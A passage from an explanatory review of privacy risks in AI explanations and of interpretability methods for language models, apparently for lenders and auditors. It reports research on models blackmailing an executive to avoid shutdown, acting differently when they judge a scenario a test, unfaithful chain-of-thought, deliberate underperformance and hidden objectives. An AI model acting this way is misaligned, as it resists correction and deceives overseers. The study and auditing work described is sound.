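If g(x) is 0.9 and the weights are 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For counterfactuals, the attacker measures the distance from the record to its counterfactual. The attacker then compares the distance with a threshold set using records whose membership is already known.

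The table gives the percentage of correct answers on equal numbers of members and non-members. Growing Spheres is a counterfactual method that searches outwards from a record until the decision changes.

| Attack | Purchase-100 | Texas-100 | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "member" if the model classifies the record correctly | 69.2 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| LIME, one query | 85.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Growing Spheres, one query | 95.0 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
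| 10,000 queries, no explanations | 87.4 | 80.3 | 89.2 |

On Texas-100, LIME did no better than the simplest guess. The last row comes from an earlier paper's experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that explanations mainly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Growing Spheres uses only the model's decisions, so anyone with enough queries could run the same search without the company's help.

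The networks in these tests were also easy to attack. The simplest guess is right 50% of the time plus half the gap between training and test accuracy, so the first row implies gaps of 30 to 38 percentage points. On Adult Income, where Hamdache and colleagues report no such gap, all three counterfactual methods they tried were right between 49% and 51% of the time. A lender can measure this gap before releasing anything, though a small gap doesn't rule out leaks about a few unusual records.

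The attacker also needs some records that they know were or weren't in the training set. The main experiments used 270 to 300 members and as many non-members to set the threshold, although about 30 of each worked nearly as well in a separate test. An attacker might get such records by contributing to a shared training set or from a leak.

An accuracy of 95% can also mislead when members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 were in the training data, and correctly classifies 95% of each group. The attacker finds nine or ten members but wrongly names about 50 others, so about five in six accusations are false. Hamdache and colleagues do not report how many members the attack finds at a low rate of false accusations, which would show whether it can identify anyone with confidence.

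### Reconstructing the record behind an explanation

Someone who has never been in any training data can still lose private information through an explanation of their own case. In a linear model whose features are treated as independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average:

φ = w · (x − average)

Suppose a leaked report gives an applicant's income a score of 20. If the weight is 0.002 and the average income is 30,000, then the applicant's income is 20/0.002 = 10,000 above average, or 40,000.

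The attacker can learn the weight and the average by applying for loans. If an application with an income of 20,000 gets a score of −20 and one with 50,000 gets 40, the score rises by 60 over 30,000, so the weight is 0.002. The score is therefore zero at an income of 30,000, which is the average. Luo and colleagues used a similar attack on more complex models on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They sent their own inputs, learned how explanations related to features, and then estimated another person's features from that person's report.

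Their attack generally worked best on neural networks and on the features that mattered most to the model. The linear formula suggests why it worked better on important features. An error of 1 in the score becomes an error of 1/w in the income, which is 500 if the weight is 0.002 and 5,000 if it is 0.0002. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values reveal the input to a linear regression without error, but commercial services usually return estimates.

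Zhao and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the original image from a prediction and a heat map. Heat maps improved the reconstructions over predictions alone, and maps for several classes improved them further. When a service gave no explanations, the researchers still improved the reconstructions by making their own heat maps with a substitute model.

An explanation can even reveal a field that the model never receives. Duddu and Boutet removed attributes such as race and sex from the data, but could still infer them from explanations because other fields carried the same information. In the fairness example, an attacker can infer from a negative score for region that a loan applicant lives in the south. If the two groups are the same size, this raises the chance that the applicant belongs to group B from 50% to 64%. In Duddu and Boutet's experiments, explanations alone revealed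 more than predictions alone.

### What each defence protects

No defence in the review covers every attack, so a claim that explanations are "privacy-preserving" has to specify what they protect.

| Defence | What it can protect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Training records | The applicant's own record, and the model |
| Noise, clipping and masking of scores | Membership, in tests so far | The model and the applicant's record, unless tested |
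| Differentially private counterfactuals | The model | Explanations that attackers compute themselves |
| Limits on queries | The model, against repeated queries | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
| Access controls and deletion of old reports | The applicant's own record | Reports that applicants share |

The simplest defence is to make the explanation less precise. If the lender rounds the income score of 20 to the nearest 10, the true score could be anything from 15 to 25, and the income anything from $37,500 to $42,500. If the lender says only that income counted in the applicant's favour, the attacker learns that she earns more than $30,000. Rounding a counterfactual hides the boundary in the same way, but the lender might then tell an applicant that she needs another $2,000 of income when $1,640 would be enough.

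Random noise is less reliable. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the score. An attacker who can request the explanation 100 times and average the answers reduces that standard deviation to 1, which is enough to estimate the income to within about 500. The lender can prevent this by storing the first noisy answer and returning it every time, but the attacker may still average over very similar applications. In one study of copied image models, altering the explanations reduced the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

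Protecting predictions doesn't protect explanations released alongside them. Liu and colleagues tested their membership attack against MemGuard, which disguises a model's confidence scores. The attack still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried to make the explanations themselves leak less. They tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets and measured how many training examples an attacker could identify from explanations alone at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For methods with settings, such as the number of image patches in LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less. For the others, they capped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise. They report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, while explanations lost at most 3.3% of their utility on average.

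These results are promising, but Ben Hmida and colleagues use "utility" to mean stability, so the figure doesn't show that the altered explanations were still faithful. They offer no formal guarantee, and an adaptive attack might recover some of the signal. Some methods also still leaked a lot after the explanations were altered. On traffic-sign pictures, the share of members that integrated gradients revealed fell from 43.5% to 15.9%, which is still 159 out of 1,000 members identified with one false accusation.

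The attack may detect unfamiliar pictures as well as membership. When Ben Hmida and colleagues prepared it using members and non-members from the same source, it found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members, where guessing would find 0.1%. It became strong when they used non-members from a different source.

Attribute inference has received less attention. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic training data, differentially private training and noisy explanations as defences against the attack by Duddu and Boutet. The best combination of defence and explanation method reduced the risk by 49.47% while maintaining the model's utility and the quality of its explanations.

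### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

Differential privacy limits any membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Its definition, in which a smaller ε means stronger privacy, implies that

share of members found ≤ e^ε · (share of non-members wrongly named) + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the bound is far above 100% even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it guarantees nothing. Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their method with private training at ε between 8 and 10. Private training often reduced leakage in practice, but LIME still revealed 18.5% of members on the traffic signs.

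The guarantee extends to an explanation only if the company computes it from the private model alone. Some methods also use real records. SHAP uses background data, and NICE, a counterfactual method, starts from a real record that received a different decision. Anyone whose record is used this way needs separate protection.

This may help explain a worrying result in *Explanations Leak*. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on brain recordings and attacked them with and without NICE counterfactuals. Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77% against an ordinary network, and from 27% to 79% against one trained with differential privacy (ε = 3). They conclude that counterfactuals can undermine differential privacy.

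The second comparison exaggerates the gain from counterfactuals. On a yes-or-no question, an attacker who is right 27% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 73% of the time, so the gain could be as small as 6 points. Accuracy below 50% is a sign of a badly calibrated attack or unequal groups, and it should not reassure a company that its training data are safe.

Privacy made the networks much less accurate. On the brain recordings, accuracy fell from 96% to 82% at ε = 1 and to 90% at ε = 10, and on an indoor-location dataset it fell from 100% to 40% and 86%. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that privacy barely affected the counterfactuals, since on the brain recordings they were about as close to the original records at every level of privacy. But a nearby counterfactual is of little use to an applicant if the model's decisions are often wrong.

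Other studies found more damage to explanations. Liu and colleagues reported that practical levels of private training could substantially harm accuracy and explanation quality. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that moving the decision boundary can make recourse harder to act on. The effect evidently depends on the explanation method and on how researchers define quality, so a company has to measure the effect on the explanations it plans to release.

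### Who bears the risk

The company decides what to release, but people outside it bear much of the risk. Membership inference exposes people whose records the company used in the past and who may never see an explanation. Inversion exposes current applicants, who may have no choice about submitting their data.

The risk is also uneven within each group. Oksuz and colleagues note that attacks repeatedly identify outliers and difficult records more easily, because a network is more likely to memorise a record that resembles few others. Members of a small minority may be overrepresented among such records. If an attack identifies 100 of 10,000 people in the training data, and 60 of them belong to a minority of 500, the average risk is 1%, but the risk is 12% for the minority and about 0.4% for everyone else. Reporting only the average would hide this difference, so a company should measure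 leakage for each group and for the most exposed records.

There is little evidence that explanations protect privacy. An explanation may reveal that a lender used a field it had no right to use, and the applicant can then object. But a score of zero for a field doesn't show that the lender never collected it, and Duddu and Boutet show that removing a field doesn't keep it secret. A company could also use explanations internally to find records that its model has memorised. Cohen and colleagues used self-influence, a measure of how much a record affects the model's loss on that same record, to identify which records were in the training data. But they demonstrated an attack and did not show that anyone had used the scores to protect people.

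### The legal duty to explain

A company often cannot avoid these risks by refusing to explain. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

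The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the law may favour a kind of explanation that reveals the decision boundary. But the ruling does not require exact gradients or Shapley values. A lender might meet the duty by telling the applicant in plain words which fields counted most and giving one rounded change that would have reversed the refusal.

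A company also cannot refuse outright by claiming its model is a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The authority can therefore see more detail than the applicant. American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision significantly affects the person. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such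 as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. However, Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so a lender should not assume without legal advice that the postponement covers it.

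## Explaining language models: stated reasoning and internal features

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask the model itself for reasons. Language models write text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and many now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. It is easy to accept because it is plausible and reads like a person's reasoning. Researchers also try to break the network's internal activations into features that a person can name. Both kinds of explanation need the same tests of faithfulness and stability as a saliency map.

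### The hint experiment

The standard test of stated reasoning plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example B.
2. Ask it again with an added cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions for which the answer changes from B to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

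The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a cue in the prompt for which the model's stated reasoning mentions that cue. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can rationalise an answer that came from a superficial cue in the prompt. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead of the question, by cutting it short or inserting errors. The models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the stated reasoning.

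Newer models do better on the hint test, but the results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports faithfulness rates of 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 56.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think, both open-weight models. The rate also depends on which text the tester reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In 11.8%, neither did. A tester who read only the final answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

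These rates are less exact than they look, because answers can also change by chance. Suppose a cue is added to 1,000 four-option questions, and 200 answers move to the hinted option while 40 move to each of the other two. About 40 of the 200 would probably have moved without the cue, so in those cases there was no influence to disclose. If 120 of the 200 chains of thought mention the cue, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be as high as 75% (120 of 160). Even a chain of thought that mentions the cue may not disclose its influence, since it may mention the user's opinion and then give a different reason for agreeing with it.

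Experiments with hints can test only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions without hints and looks for contradictions. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and gives a tidy argument each time, at least one argument did not come from a consistent comparison. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

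### When the task needs the reasoning

A network can easily leave a hint out of its stated reasoning, because it can follow the hint without writing out any steps. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues replied in a 2025 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite failing such tests. If a problem takes too many steps for the network to solve in its internal layers alone, it has to write the intermediate results in the text, where a reader can see them.

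A developer can check whether a task is of this kind by making the model answer without a chain of thought. If accuracy falls from 90% to 20%, the chain of thought contributes to the model's answers, but if accuracy stays at 90%, it may not contribute at all.

This reply is useful to an auditor who wants to know how a model planned a complicated task, but much less useful for detecting discrimination. A name that suggests an applicant's ethnic group can influence a loan decision without any intermediate steps, even if the model needs the written reasoning to calculate affordability. A chain of thought that never mentions ethnicity is therefore weak evidence that ethnicity had no effect, and swapping the names remains the better test.

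Some researchers now measure monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect what matters about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work in which models could appear faithful but be hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors. Monitorability also varied sharply between model families.

### Testing internal features

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the list h as a sum of a few directions:

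h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions dᵢ are called features, b is a constant, and the strengths zᵢ are never negative and mostly zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises the sum of the strengths or keeps only the k largest (TopK). Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "legal language". Another language model often writes the label, and the feature scores well if its label predicts where it will be active.

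In a test similar to weight randomisation for saliency maps, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that, in many settings, the features scored about as well for reconstruction and labelling as features from trained models. A plausible reason is that even a random network passes on information about which word it received, so a feature for the word "bank" can be correct in both kinds of model. The scores therefore cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned, and Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are.

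In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and instead fixed either the autoencoder's feature directions or its pattern of activity to random values.

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
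| Changing the output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing result is the most problematic of the three because a successful intervention is usually the best evidence that a feature matters. The result does not prove that trained features are meaningless, but a company that reports such scores should also report the random baseline.

Features also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the starting weights. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features learned from one layer of Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty. Because the language model stayed the same, the variation comes entirely from the explanation method, as with repeated runs of LIME.

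Some of the missing features may be the same information divided up differently. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart can reach any point in a plane when they are scaled by non-negative amounts and added together. They still can after all three are turned by 60 degrees, although each new arrow is then at least 60 degrees from every old one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a synthetic model, where different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional space but not the same features. In real models, the features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. An auditor can reasonably give more weight to a feature that reappears when the autoencoder is retrained,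 but should not conclude much from a feature's failure to reappear.

Stability under small input changes is harder to test for text than for photographs, because text has no equivalent of faint noise. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) edits a few tokens and assumes that such a small edit usually changes the meaning only slightly, so the active concepts should also change only slightly. But adding "not" before "approved" changes one token and reverses the meaning, and a faithful feature should respond. A tester has to exclude such edits before counting a change in the active concepts as a failure.

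### Whether a circuit is unique

Features describe what a network represents at one point in the network. A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour by itself, together with an account of what each piece does. Researchers often treat a circuit as the mechanism behind a behaviour, which assumes that the behaviour has only one such circuit.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes.

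They judged a circuit by the share of inputs on which its output differed from the whole network's. They tested a recipe with interchange interventions. The tester runs the network on one input, replaces the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result with those from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the recipe predicts.

Many circuits had zero error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of its neurons. Two algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. Therefore several explanations passed even deliberately strict tests that had every possible input available. We can't infer from networks this small how many circuits a large language model has, but nobody can check every candidate in a large one.

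Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants only to predict or change an output can use any circuit that does so reliably. But removing a behaviour for safety is harder than reproducing it. If two circuits can each produce a harmful answer, an engineer who disables one may leave the other working, much as a retrained model comes to rely on a duplicate feature.

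### Reading words a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach from sparse autoencoders. Working on Anthropic's Claude models, they look for activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. They compute the derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to those at an earlier layer, and average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

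J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the top few tokens form a readable list. Averaging J over prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt, so the list shows what the activation tends to make the model write in general, which may differ from its role in the current sentence. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the readings by intervening.

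For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this changed the answer to fit the substituted concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

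Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether any representation of the concept would work as well. They built a representation of each concept without their method and split it into two parts: a combination of at most 25 of the word directions, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. Exchanging the first part produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, and exchanging the remainder did so in 28%. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions, the 28% fell to 6%.

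Other tasks did not depend on these directions. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the language as French and give "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared on the list in all these tasks, whether or not the swap had an effect. A word's appearance on the list therefore does not show that the model is using it, just as a highlighted hospital tag does not show that an X-ray classifier relies on it.

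A broader intervention removed the ten most active word directions at each position. When the removal covered enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but it barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This supports the reply about necessary reasoning, because the written steps seem to replace results the network would otherwise have to hold internally.

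The most relevant case for safety is a staged scenario in which emails given to the model show that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model processed the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lists. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions of that kind and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs whose reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13. An evaluator who counted only blackmail attempts would have concluded that the model never makes them, and would have missed that this was partly because it treated the scenario as artificial.

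The method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these directions, so a list with nothing suspicious on it does not rule out such behaviour. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who open the commentary, also recall earlier work by Gurnee's group, in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had obtained the sum.

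### Do internals help auditors find a planted fault?

Interventions can show that a feature matters without showing that anyone would have found it in time. Auditing games test whether people can find a hidden fault. One team trains a model to have the fault, and a second team, which does not know what it is, tries to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

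Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. This was a problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where a single team audited ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed. The team tried several techniques that looked promising, including sparse autoencoders, only after it knew which models were underperforming on purpose.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to disclose it when asked. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each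 model 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Second model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Second model prompts the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Second model writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to internals. Tools that used internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. These models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against disclosure. The rate stayed at about 34% on models trained on example conversations, and the agent did slightly worse with the tools on models that had the stronger training against disclosure.

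The comparison mixes the effect of access to internals with the effect of extra help. The best tools came with a second model that wrote many varied prompts, and the tools' output did not count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. The sparse-autoencoder tool analysed 50 generic prompts. When the agent had to write its own openings or texts to continue, the best tools did no better than chatting, so much of their advantage came from the extra help. The agent also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

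The success rate also does not account for false positives. Every target had a planted behaviour, and an audit still counted as a success if nine guesses were wrong and the tenth was right. An auditor who must decide whether a real model has any fault would need to know how often the same procedure reports a fault in a model that has none.

Planting a fault can also make it unusually easy or hard to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, report that one of their training procedures filled a model's activations with the word it was meant to conceal, which made the internal tools unrealistically effective. In their main evaluation, those tools consistently worked better than reading the model's inputs and outputs, but other techniques worked better still. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the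 secret in its activations.

Poor training can have the opposite effect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published models with hidden decision rules, using a gentler method to teach each the same rule. The published versions had lost some general ability, with a score on a conversation test that was 85.7% of the original model's. The logit lens, which applies a model's output weights to its intermediate activations, improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. In a separate set of 19 models, it also worked better on those with more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Results on test models might therefore not carry over to products, since a tool may fail only because the test model is damaged, or succeed only because the model is heavily marked.

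### Building interpretability into a language model

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for tables with meaningful fields and has seemed hardest to apply to text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to extend it to text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that explanations of ordinary models fail because nothing in training ties the explanation to the prediction. Removing a word creates an input unfamiliar to the model, a feature may play no part in the output, and a chain of thought can describe reasoning that did not happen. They therefore train the model so that particular explanations have to be correct.

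Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Its developer, Guide Labs, first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. A layer just before the output then expresses the model's activations in terms of these concepts, so that the score for each possible next token y is an exact sum:

score(y) = Σ (contribution of each concept to y) + remainder

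Suppose the score for "refuse" is 3.2, made up of 2.0 from a concept labelled "debt", 0.5 from "unemployment" and a remainder of 0.7. Removing "debt" at that layer lowers the score to exactly 1.2. A user can also suppress the concept to change what the model writes. But if "debt" also adds 2.0 to the score for "approve", it doesn't affect the choice between the two words, so the user has to compare contributions across possible answers.

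The training also hides random tokens and has the model fill them in. Because the model has been trained on hidden tokens, the effect of hiding one no longer reflects an unfamiliar input, which was the main objection to deletion tests. A third kind of explanation retrieves training texts that the model represents similarly to the input, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these texts caused the output.

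In matched experiments over a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concept layer changed performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, and measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison is less controlled because those models also differed in data and design. All the results come from the company that makes Steerling-8B.

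The design also guarantees less than "interpretable" suggests, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The sum is exact only from the concept layer onwards, and an ordinary deep network still determines which concepts are present. Hiding one token at a time also has the same flaw as occlusion, which gave a salary and a guarantor scores of zero when either was enough for approval.

A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's reported contribution to the score would be exactly right, but an auditor who trusted the label would miss the gender discrimination.
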